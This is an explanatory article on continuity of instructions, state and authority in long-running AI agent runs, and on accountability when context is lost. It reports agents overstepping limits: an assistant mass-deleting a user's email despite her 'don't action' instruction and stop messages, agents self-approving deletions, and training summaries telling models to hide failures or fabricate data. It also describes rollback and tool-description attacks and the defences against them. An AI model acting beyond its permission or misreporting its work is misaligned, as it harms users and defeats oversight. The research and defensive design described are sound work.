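# Continuity of state, sequence and authority in multi-step AI agent runs, and accountability when context is lost

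## How an agent carries a task across many steps

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that read from or change outside systems such as a file store, a mailbox or a bank's payment service. Companies now leave agents to work for hours or days on jobs like rewriting software or clearing a month of invoices. A run of that length is a series of separate calls to the model. Ordinary software connects these calls by storing what each one produced and loading what the next one needs.

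If one step is not properly connected to the next, the agent can lose an instruction, repeat a step it has already finished, or continue work that its user has called off. It can then be hard to establish who approved what. Engineers treat these failures as a problem of databases, distributed systems and computer security. The question of who must answer for the result belongs to law and the study of public administration.

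### One run, step by step

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls, stores its state and restarts it after a failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) treats the model as a mathematical function that takes in text and returns text. Such a function needs a harness because it has no lasting state, no way to call another program and no awareness of time.

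The basic cycle is short. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lays it out for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. For Codex this holds a description of what the agent may do without asking, any standing instructions from the developer and the user, the current working directory, and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder.
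3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds both the request and the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the whole lengthened prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool.

The model acts on the outside world only through the harness, which carries out the actions specified in the model's text output. Many tool calls only read information, but others have side effects, which are changes to outside systems, such as payments or deletions. Side effects remain whatever happens to the agent afterwards, so wiping the conversation does not reverse a payment. For this reason, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, that side effects must remain traceable to whatever stored state authorised them.

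The resending in step 4 is normal practice. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request, because by default the service keeps nothing between requests. A trial feature stores the conversation, but only until five minutes after the last request. OpenAI offers longer storage but, according to its *Conversation state*, still bills all the earlier input again at every request in the chain.

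According to Anthropic's guide, a developer may write the earlier replies in the history by hand instead of using the model's own. The model has no memory of its own to check them against, so at step 200 it works from whatever account of steps 1 to 199 the harness has given it.

The text that the model receives at a given step is its context, and the maximum size of that text is the context window. Roitman writes the constraint as a sum:

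C ≥ S + M + T + H + R

A model's context window has a fixed size. It must hold the standing instructions, material fetched from storage, descriptions of the tools, the history so far and enough free room for the model's reply. The history grows with every step, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls while answering a single message, so a long run eventually needs more space than the window has.

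The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier context with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, so that the run can continue. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, point out that agents often keep the full transcript in storage but no longer work from it, because summarizing it again for every query would be too slow and expensive. For a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or part of one), they calculate that a fresh 100,000-token summary would cost $13 at the rates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore continue from the shortened version, and the next compaction works on the output of the last one.

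### Stopping, restarting and sharing the work

A run that lasts for days also has to survive crashes. The harness keeps a session, the stored runtime state it can resume from. In the first design described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the session was stored in the same container as everything else, so if the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic's engineers then moved the session into a separate log that the harness can add to but not rewrite. When a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

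Some systems also save checkpoints, copies of a run's state at one moment, to which the run can return. An agent that doesn't know it has been rolled back may act on outdated context and repeat its mistakes, so *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agent state, has the harness notify the agent of the rollback.

An agent needs credentials, such as tokens, keys or passwords, to prove to outside services that its requests are permitted. Anthropic stores some credentials in a vault, and a separate program fetches the right one and makes the call, so neither the model nor the harness handles the credential. An agent may also hand part of the job to a sub-agent, which runs its own loop with its own context. The sub-agent starts with only what the parent or the harness passes to it, so it may lack information that its parent has.

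All of this is, loosely, the agent's working memory, kept so that the next step can happen, whereas a record about the agent is kept so that a person can later check what took place. The same file may serve both purposes, as Anthropic's session log could. But a compaction summary can be good memory and a poor record, because it is written to help the model continue and a later reader cannot see what it left out.

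### What has to carry over

*Instructions and context* come first because a user notices their absence soonest. They include the goal, the facts the agent needs, and any side constraints. A side constraint is a user's instruction about how a task may be done, and it stays in force until the user changes or withdraws it. An agent can lose any of these while its access and its understanding of the task are intact. Willison's blog quotes Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, as saying that an agent emptied her inbox in February 2026 after compaction dropped her instruction to wait for her approval.

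*Current state* is how the task stands now, including which steps are finished, which are blocked and which the user has cancelled. *ElephantAgent* (2026), a security design for agents, sets a strict standard under which the agent may act, at every cycle, only on the latest version of the state, and only if that state has developed through legitimate changes from an approved starting point. This excludes forged versions as well as true ones that have been superseded.

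An experiment in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) suggests that having accurate state in the context does not ensure that an agent acts on it. The researchers gave agents simulated purchasing projects and told them to perform each step once, unless the user ordered it redone. In one episode, the user mentioned a finished step again under a new work-order number but did not order it redone. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-235B, had an accurate checklist in its context that marked the step as done. It acknowledged this in its reply and then booked the step a second time, even though the instruction and the checklist were both intact.

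The same model completed 38% of many such projects without an error when it had only the transcript, and 55% with the checklist. It completed 98% when separate software refused any booking that broke the rules. The model could not reason before each turn in these runs. Allowing reasoning narrowed the gaps, but it eliminated the failure to act on written state only for a frontier model.

*The order of events* is easy to overlook because a list of completed steps looks complete without it. Suppose a user tells an agent to back up a database and then delete the old entries. The agent still has the instruction and permission for both actions, and the task list correctly shows both as done. If the deletion ran first, the backup lacks the deleted entries, but the list doesn't show that. Order also determines which of two conflicting statements applies. When a user changes the approval settings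 during a Codex run, the harness adds a new message describing them and leaves the old one in place, partly because altering earlier text would make the next call cost more. The agent then has to follow the later description. If a summary kept both descriptions but lost their order, each would be accurately recorded, but the agent couldn't tell from the summary which one applies.

*Authority* is the permission to act, and it comes from a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Suppose a manager gives an agent access to her calendar for one project. When the project ends, the stored credential still works. The agent still has its instructions and an ordered record of the meetings it has booked, and it keeps booking more. Ding and colleagues describe this general pattern, in which a cached credential grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. Restarting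 the run does not help, because a session preserves the point where work can resume but not the approval for it.

These four need different remedies, even though they tend to fail together in practice and can look like a single memory problem. A better summary will not cancel a credential, for example, and cancelling one credential will not stop an agent from using another valid one to pay the wrong invoice. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on the subject and found more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve state than to how to govern, repair or discard it.

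### Accountability

When an agent has done something it should not have, people ask who is accountable, but they often mean several things at once, so a narrow definition helps. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) is about the European Union's institutions, but its terms also apply here. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's actors are individuals and organisations, and the forum might be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office.

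Bovens distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information by the possibility of consequences, though they need not follow in every case. He also says that transparency is not enough. By this standard, a company that publishes every log of every agent run has not yet made anyone accountable if nobody in particular has the standing to question the company about them.

Accountability is different from causation, blame and legal liability. Causation is about what produced an outcome, and a crash can cause a double payment even though a crash cannot be held accountable. Blame is a finding that someone acted badly, whereas a forum may hear the whole account and approve of what the actor did. Legal liability is an obligation that a court will enforce, such as paying damages, while the consequences in Bovens's sense can be as informal as a damaged reputation.

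A forum still needs to know the causes. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen as saying that accountability includes establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility, along with standards for judging conduct and the means to sanction it. If the facts are missing, the forum may make no progress even when it can ask questions and the actor is willing to answer.

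### The invoice run

In an invented example, a finance manager tells an agent on Monday morning to pay the month's supplier invoices under 500 euros, but to pay nothing until she has seen the list. The agent reads several hundred emails and attachments, and by evening the harness has compacted its context into a summary. On Tuesday the agent passes part of the work to a sub-agent. That afternoon the harness crashes, and a new one resumes from the session. Late Tuesday night the manager withdraws her approval for one supplier because of a dispute over a delivery. On Wednesday the bank statement shows two payments of 480 euros to this supplier for a single invoice.

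The company's auditor would want to ask:

- Was the instruction to wait for the list still in the agent's context, and in the sub-agent's, when the first payment went out?
- Did the manager see a list before then, and was it the list the agent paid from?
- What did the agent's stored state show about the first payment at the moment the second one left?
- Did the harness crash before the bank accepted a payment, or after the bank accepted it and before the result reached the session?
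- Did each payment leave before or after the manager withdrew her approval?
- Where did her withdrawal arrive: in the agent's context, in the sub-agent's, at the bank, or in none of them?
- Which of the two agents requested each payment, with whose credential, and what did that credential permit?
- Which records bear on these questions, who kept them, and could anyone have changed them since?
- Who has to explain the double payment, to whom, and what can happen to them if the explanation is not good enough?

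## Instructions lost when the context is summarised

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, to go through her email. Her instruction, as Willison quotes it, was to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting messages in bulk. A screenshot of the chat shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it not to do that, then to stop, and at 6:03 writing "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

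Yue blames compaction, which she says her real inbox was large enough to trigger. This is plausible, but it rests on her word. Nobody appears to have published a technical investigation, which would need the summary the agent was working from. Her explanation is also incomplete, because an earlier compaction can't have removed the stop messages she sent after the deletions had begun.

### How compaction works

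Most agents compact their context in three steps:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction when they reach a set share of the context window. In symbols, it waits until ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history, L is the size of the window and α is the chosen share. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, give 90 to 95% as the usual value of α. The developer who wrote *Building an internal agent* chose 80%.
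2. The harness sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, with a prompt to summarise it.
3. The harness swaps the summary in for the history. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) normally stay, and some harnesses also keep the last few turns word for word.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted histories of about 100,000 tokens in *Lost in Context Compaction*, making them 182 times shorter on average.

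The summary prompt affects what the model keeps. Anthropic's default prompt calls for anything that would help the agent continue, such as the current state and next steps, but does not mention constraints. Pi, the prompt that OpenClaw uses, has a fixed heading for constraints and preferences. The Codex prompt, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, also lists constraints and user preferences as things to include. Models often leave constraints out even when developers explicitly ask for them.

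Some agents do not rely on summaries alone. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Claude Code first tries steps that need less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs, and OpenCode can delete old outputs. Codex summarises the whole conversation and warns users that doing this repeatedly can make the model less accurate.

### A limit on what any summary can hold

Tirmazi and colleagues also give compaction a mathematical model. They treat it as a game between the agent and an adversary who chooses what the agent will later need to know. The agent's history is a set of items X, and the summary may be at most B long. The game runs as follows:

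m = Cond(X), with m no longer than B

a = Int(m, q)

The condenser (Cond) is the model call that writes the summary m. The interpreter (Int) is a later call that reads m and answers a question q. A value function scores the answer from 0 to 1, and the error is 1 minus that score. The agent has to finalise m before it receives q.

The main result is that this game is identical to one-way communication, a known problem in computer science. Alice holds some data and sends one message to Bob, who must answer a question using only that message. Alice is the condenser and Bob is the interpreter. The shortest summary that keeps the error below a given level is therefore exactly as long as the shortest message that does so for Alice and Bob. Theorists have already proved minimum message lengths for many kinds of question, and the same minimums apply to summaries, however good the model is.

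The model covers a single compaction, which is the most favourable case, because later ones can only lose more.

They tested Anthropic's compaction service against this standard. They gave it 15,000 items and told it that they would later ask only whether a given item was in the set. After compaction, the model's answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a simple data structure designed for this kind of question, did much better at the same size. A control experiment showed that compaction had caused the errors.

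This limit matters when an agent needs many details from its history, but it doesn't explain what happened to Yue. Her instruction was about a dozen words long and would fit in almost any summary. If compaction lost it, the cause was how the model selected what to include.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's account. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. The agent had a working delete tool with no approval gate. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it using the Pi prompt. A scripted user then wrote something like "Keep going." and never approved a deletion.

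The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 runs, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them. When the scripted user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The constraint was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 runs. Splitting the 30 runs with deletions accordingly gives:

| Constraint in the summary | Runs | Runs with deletions | Share |
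|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| Present | 25 | 2 | 8% |

The gap is large, but the sample is smaller than it looks. The researchers made only 20 summaries, of which 15 lacked the constraint and five contained it. They continued each summary five times with different wording, and runs from the same summary are not independent tests. The zero before compaction also comes from only 20 separate histories, at an earlier stage of the task, when the agent still had much of the inbox to read and perhaps less reason to start deleting.

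### How often constraints disappear

To measure the loss more broadly, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called CONPACT. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as not sending emails on the user's behalf or using metric units, and inserted each into 50 long histories in each of three settings: ordinary chat, tool use and web research. A judge model then checked whether the summary still contained the constraint. Its judgements matched a human reader's on all 50 examples compared.

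The compactors retained 17% of the constraints on average, but the published figures average about half for GPT-5.4-mini and about 6% for the other six compactors. Two of those six shorten the context without summarising it, one by keeping the last five turns and the other by deleting low-value tokens, and both retained almost none of the constraints. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's retention ranged from 98% in research runs to 7% in chat.

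The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people wrote in real GitHub issues, and the histories of coding agents that worked on those issues. No compactor retained more than 28.6% of the constraints.

Several things changed the odds:

- *Position.* Models tended to retain constraints that came later in the history. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt, in tool-use histories, retention was 36% when the constraint was in the first user message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message. The summary prompt comes at the end, so the researchers attribute this to distance from the prompt.
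- *Length.* Retention reached about 90% in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. Compacting earlier would therefore help each summary, but a long run would then need more of them.
- *Wording.* With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b retained 9% of mildly worded constraints in tool-use histories. Calling the constraint important raised this to 22%, and also saying that it applied for the rest of the session raised it to 24%.
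- *Repetition.* Stating a constraint several times helped, but the benefit levelled off at around 30 repetitions.
- *The summary prompt.* Adding an explicit request to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention in chat from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 3% to 38% for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

It is natural for a user to state a constraint once, politely, at the start of a long job, but a constraint given that way is among the most likely to be lost when the context is summarised.

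Salle and colleagues studied stronger models on longer tasks. In one of their tests, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. After compaction, the rules remain in the context only if the summary includes them. The summary prompt contained an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

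| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The losses grew over a run. On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65. Once a summary has omitted a rule, nothing restores it. The mix of models may also explain part of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.6 compacted much less often than the others and so contributes little to the later averages.

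Task scores barely reflected this. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, however, did worse with frequent compaction on one benchmark, which involves replicating research papers. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The researchers argue that compaction does little harm on most benchmarks because the agent's work is on disk. After compaction, the agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but it cannot recover a rule that existed only in the conversation.

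They found the same pattern in real use. They extracted 269 constraints from 44 coding conversations between people and agents, then checked whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries lost 19% of the constraints overall. They lost only 6% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what not to touch. With a second judge model from another company, the overall loss was 24.5%, and the broad pattern was the same.

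It may seem odd that one paper finds 17% retention and the other 81%. They were measuring rather different things:

- More than a third of the 269 constraints were feature requirements, which are close to being the task itself. The nearest match to Wang and colleagues' side constraints is the "how to work" and "do not touch" groups, where retention was about 64%.
- Wang and colleagues mostly tested small open models, with one constraint planted at the start of a history that often had nothing to do with it. The 269 constraints came from people steering a job in progress, using Claude Code.
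- Wang and colleagues' judge required the summary to state the constraint, while Salle and colleagues' judge also accepted a clear implication.

Neither figure is a good estimate for a current agent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since these tests, and the spread between GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to do this helped.

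### Whether the loss causes the violation

When an agent breaks a rule that its summary omits, the omission may not be the cause. The agent might have broken the rule anyway, or started breaking it before the summary was written.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the cleanest test. Each episode began with a company policy, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that the policy forbade. When the policy was fully visible, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes. Among the compacted episodes that a judge model checked, the violation rate was 0% when the policy was still in the summary and 38% when it was missing.

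Two further tests by Chen give strong evidence that agents broke the policy because the summaries left it out. In the first, an agent running on the open model GLM-5.1 broke the policy 60% of the time when the summary lacked it. When Chen put the policy back into the same summary, the rate fell to 0%. In the second test, one model wrote the summary and a different one acted on it. Violation rates were 7 to 13% with summaries by GLM-5.1, whichever model was acting, and 33 to 93% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

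However, Chen's conditions made violations likely. The request asked outright for the forbidden action, and the summaries had to be very short. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the policy rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. The effect was also much weaker for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number.

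The evidence from Salle and colleagues is much less clear, because whether cheating began before the first compaction depended on the model. According to their appendix, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it had already done so before the first compaction. The same was true of 1 of 11 such runs for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Their main text nevertheless says that cheating began before the first compaction, which would mean that compaction could not have started it.

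The timing for the two GPT models is consistent with compaction causing the violations, but it is weak evidence because their summaries nearly always lacked most of the rules. It is more informative to compare the rules a summary omitted with those it kept. Agents broke omitted rules before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases and kept rules in 3 of 1,040. In the real conversations, agents broke 7 of the 24 omitted rules that later became relevant, and 26 of 137 kept ones. Agents broke omitted rules at a higher rate in both comparisons, but both differences could be due to chance, and the researchers do not claim that omitting the rules caused the violations.

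I think the two sets of results are compatible: what seems to matter is whether the next step leads towards the forbidden action.

In Chen's episodes, a user directly requested the prohibited action. In ProgramBench, the agent had to think of the shortcut itself, and in the real conversations, half of the omitted constraints never became relevant again. Yue's case is closer to Chen's, because deleting the emails is the obvious next step for an agent that has just listed which ones to delete.

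An agent can violate a constraint even when it is still in the context. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of the 100 runs where the user had just repeated the constraint. In one of these, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

A further test by Wang and colleagues separates the effect of compaction from that of a long history. They used six of the constraints and let gpt-oss-120b respond freely, with tools. It complied 28% of the time when it was never given the constraint, and 73% when the constraint was in a long, uncompacted history. After compaction it complied 32% of the time, little better than without the constraint. Compliance was almost 100% when the constraint was placed directly after the summary. Repeating the constraint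 may have worked less well for the inbox agent because it had to keep complying for many steps, whereas these tests required only one response.

### Keeping constraints in a separate register

If placing a constraint after the summary works this well, the harness can do it automatically. Wang and colleagues have a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrives and pick out any instruction that should outlast the current request. The harness stores these in a register outside the conversation and attaches the register to every new summary:

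new context = C(H) + S

Here C(H) is the ordinary summary of the history and S is the register. The summarising model never rewrites S, so repeated compaction cannot degrade it.

The register held 90% of the constraints in chat, 94% in tool use and 95% in research. Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds. Chen tested a similar method, which reinserts the policy after each compaction using about 47 tokens, and recorded no violations in the main experiment.

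There are still several ways for a register to fail:

- It covers only what the user wrote. A company policy that the agent loaded from a file would not be in it, although Chen found that compaction loses those too. Policies in the system prompt were safe in Chen's tests, because the harness did not compact it.
- The small model discards uncertain cases. It did worst on constraints about actions, the kind Yue gave, and missed 17% of these in chat.
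- The published design adds constraints and filters out duplicates, but describes no step for removing one. If the finance manager in the invoice example approves the list, the register could still contain her instruction to wait. A rollback could also bring back an outdated register.
- The register is only text, and the agent can disregard it. Stopping a forbidden action for certain takes a check outside the model.

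Another option, used in *Building an internal agent*, is to save the full history to a file that the agent can consult. Salle and colleagues tried this and found no improvement in task scores. A saved history seems better suited to recovering facts than constraints, because an agent that has lost a constraint has no particular reason to look for it.

### Who said what

Summaries can also add things. In the original history, each message has a label showing whether it came from the user, the model or a tool. A summary merges the messages into one text by one author, which Codex introduces to the model as the work of "another language model". The model then has to rely on the summary's wording to tell a user's instruction from an agent's guess.

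A single sentence can come partly from the user and partly from the model. *LMLineage* (2026), a tool for tracing where an agent's text came from, analysed a real OpenClaw run that included two compactions. It attributed one sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model at a compaction step.

Small changes in a summary's wording can alter what the agent does. In a case from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asked an agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded the task as sending the friend the movie list. The agent then sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend had not asked for. The proposed remedy is to have a judge model compare each summary entry with its source and delete any entry that has no source. This removes entries the summary added, but cannot restore a constraint it omitted.

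Errors about permissions are more serious. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave two small open models simulated office tasks, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, so that every claim of permission in a summary could be checked against the ledger. On fresh tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained a restriction that nobody had imposed. False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3% respectively. These figures are minimums, because the judges read only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

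Of the 42 false permissions, 18 arose after someone had approved an action and then withdrawn the approval, as the manager does in the invoice example. In another 21, a person without authority had made a remark such as "cron tweaks don't need approval", and the summary treated it as permission.

Chu tested whether the false permissions mattered by replacing them with neutral filler and rerunning the tasks from the moment of compaction. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. With the full history instead of a summary, there were none. Chu had not originally planned this pooled comparison, and a later set of runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48. The evidence that invented restrictions changed the agent's behaviour was weak.

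Many of the invented restrictions seem to have come from a vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that only the rules or the user's request could require approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents still asked for the approvals they needed.

This problem also affects larger models. Chu describes two notices from OpenAI about summaries that its models wrote during training. In one case, a model followed made-up restrictions in the summary it inherited. Other summaries contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says that better grading in training later reduced the rate.

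A summary can also repeat a claim accurately but drop the warning attached to it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested this with notes that recorded an action as authorised, with a warning that nobody had verified the authorisation. Ordinary summarisers lost the warning in 10 to 13% of cases, and models that compressed the notes further for storage lost it in 36 to 90%. Hu then asked other models, acting as safety monitors, to approve or refuse the action. Without the warning, approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 60% for one monitor and from 9% to 98% for another.

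Suppose a supplier in the invoice example writes in an email that the manager has already approved the payment. On Monday the agent can see that this is only the supplier's claim, but by Tuesday the summary may list the payment as approved. When Hu told the monitors to distrust unverified claims, some still approved them and others began refusing legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the source and status of each approval as structured data attached to the claim, so they do not depend on how a model words its summary.

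## Which state is current: stale copies, rollbacks and resumed runs

An accurate record of an approval, stored with its source as Hu recommends, can still mislead an agent if someone has since withdrawn the approval. In the invoice example, the agent's notes may contain both the manager's approval of a supplier and her later withdrawal. A storage system that returns either one unaltered works correctly, but the agent should rely only on the withdrawal when deciding whether to make the next payment.

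Agents often look up stored notes by similarity, using software that compares the wording of a question with each note and returns the closest match. *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark built from facts that change over time, shows why this is a poor way to find the current version. An old and a new statement about a supplier both name the supplier, so they match a question about it almost equally well. On real facts from Wikidata, similarity search returned the outdated version 53% of the time, about as often as a random choice between the old and new versions would.

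*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that a note's link to its source stays correct after a newer record has replaced that source, so tracing a note to its source is not enough to show that the note is current. In the paper's setup, an agent that checks a note therefore receives both the original record and any record that has replaced it. The agent has a limited number of checks and learns of a replacement only if it uses one on that note.

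*STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which later information conflicted with a stored memory. Models that recognised the memory as outdated did not reliably act on the new information, and questions that assumed the old information was still true easily misled them. Similarly, in the purchasing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent acknowledged that a step was finished and then repeated it. Several research groups have therefore moved the decision about which version is current out of the model and into ordinary software.

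### A test for the latest state

*ElephantAgent*, whose strict rule about acting only on the latest state came up earlier, turns that rule into a definition that software can check. It applies to the part of the context that most needs protection, which it calls the contextual state:

C_t = (T_t, M_t)

T_t is the set of tool descriptions. M_t is the memory, which includes standing instructions, the transcript and the agent's own notes. The subscript t is the number of user requests the agent has finished. Software then computes a digest, h_t = H(C_t), a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the state changes.

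The definition compares the real system with an imaginary one that handles the same requests on a machine nobody can tamper with. The states this ideal system passes through are "faithfully evolved", and their fingerprints form a reference ledger:

L* = ((0, h_0), (1, h_1), (2, h_2), …)

A system has contextual state continuity if every state it gives the agent has a number and fingerprint that match the ledger's entry (t, h_t) for the requests finished so far. If they don't match, the run stops. A forged state fails this check because its fingerprint is wrong, and an old state fails because the ledger now has a later entry.

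A state can be "faithfully evolved" even if the model made a mistake, such as misunderstanding an instruction at step 3, because the ideal system receives the same model replies and tool results as the real one.

In the paper's main example, a company's coding agent reads its standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. Two services can review the company's code, Reviewer-A from an outside vendor and Reviewer-B in-house. Version 1 of the file approves Reviewer-A. Version 2 revokes that approval for confidential data and restricts embargoed code to Reviewer-B. An attacker with access to the agent's storage then stops the agent and restores its saved state from version 1. When a user asks the agent to send an embargoed patch to the currently authorised reviewer, the agent sends the whole patch to Reviewer-A.

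An attacker who restores version 1 can pass a signature check without forging anything. A digital signature proves who produced a file and that nobody has changed it since, and both are still true of version 1. To detect the rollback, the system has to check the file against a record that the restore cannot change. A version number or list of approved fingerprints stored beside the file would not work, because restoring the old state would restore the old number or list too.

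*ElephantAgent* therefore keeps its ledger on other machines, inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas that a machine's operator cannot read or alter. Each request goes through the following steps:

1. A checking program, also in trusted hardware, computes the fingerprint of the local state.
2. It sends the ledger a fresh random number and asks for the latest entry. The ledger service signs its reply together with that number, so an attacker cannot substitute an old reply.
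3. The checker compares the two. If the number or the fingerprint differs, it aborts the request before the model sees anything.
4. When the agent has finished, the checker adds the fingerprint of the new state to the ledger, and only then makes the local changes to that state final.

If version 2 of the file entered the ledger at step 8, the restored state belongs to step 7 or earlier and fails at the third point in this list. A user can still edit the instructions by hand, but has to approve the exact change, because the checker cannot otherwise distinguish the user's edit from tampering.

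The researchers tested this on DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent harness, with and without the protection, and compared the protection with five other defences. They also tried a second attack, in which the operator of an approved tool later adds hidden instructions to its description. The table shows how many of 10 trials leaked the targeted information.

| System | Changed tool description | Restored old state |
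|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 5 | 10 |
| Signs each memory entry and tracks its origin | 10 | 10 |
| Checks memories for consistency | 10 | 7 |
| Stores fingerprints of approved tool descriptions | 0 | 10 |
| Checks how information flows through a plan | 0 | 10 |
| Extracts only the needed data from tool results | 8 | 10 |
| *ElephantAgent* | 0 | 0 |

The unprotected model resisted half the attacks that changed a tool description to include a suspicious instruction, but none of the rollbacks, which contained nothing suspicious. The defence based on signed memory entries failed because every old entry still had a valid signature. The defence based on stored fingerprints blocked every changed tool description but failed under rollback, because the attacker had restored the old fingerprints as well.

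The experiment was small, with ten trials on one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and most of the rival defences were built to catch malicious content rather than rollbacks. But the signatures and stored fingerprints failed because of how they work, so more trials probably wouldn't change that result.

The protection added little time in tests on five coding tasks. All 50 protected runs succeeded, and they took 2% to 7% longer than unprotected ones after the researchers removed variation in the model's response time. The added time grows with the size of the state, because the checker fingerprints all of it each time. In a separate test with a 2.9-megabyte state, a step took 97 milliseconds instead of 23, not counting a real model's response time.

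### What the guarantee depends on

The researchers prove that the design satisfies their definition, given five assumptions:

- The ledger is append-only and always returns its true latest entry.
- Nobody can forge the ledger's signatures.
- Nobody can find two different states with the same fingerprint.
- The checker runs correctly inside its trusted hardware, and nothing reaches the agent without passing through it.
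- The checker and the ledger can verify each other's identity and communicate without interference.

The fourth assumption takes the most engineering work. The researchers had to read the harness's source code to find every path by which text could reach the model. One gap was that a tool's definition could change between being checked and being used. Such a change got through in all four tests run without an extra guard. The guarantee also depends on the user, who has to judge whether the starting state is safe.

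An attacker who cannot deceive the agent can still stop it by deleting its saved state or cutting its connection to the ledger. The designers accept this because they are designing for agents whose mistakes would be irreversible, such as those that move money.

The check does not stop harmful text that arrives through normal work, such as in a web page the agent reads, because that text becomes part of a legitimate new state. The ledger does help with recovery. In 10 trials, GPT-6 Astra, acting as an auditor, read the recorded history and correctly identified the step at which a malicious notice had entered. The system then returned to the last clean snapshot and closed the old ledger with an entry that no state can match, so nobody could resume from the contaminated version.

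Recovering from a snapshot discards every later update, including legitimate ones. If the last clean snapshot predated version 2 of AGENTS.md, recovery would bring back the approval of Reviewer-A until the user reapplied the update.

Even the latest state in the ledger may no longer match the facts. If the finance manager withdraws her approval by phoning the bank and nobody tells the agent, the agent's recorded state will still list the supplier as approved and will pass every check.

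### Choosing between competing changes

*ElephantAgent* gives each ledger a single checker, which handles one request at a time. Other agents have several processes that change the same stored state. The model may be updating its notes while a background process compacts the history and a person edits a permission. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a Continuity Kernel, control software that decides which of these changes takes effect.

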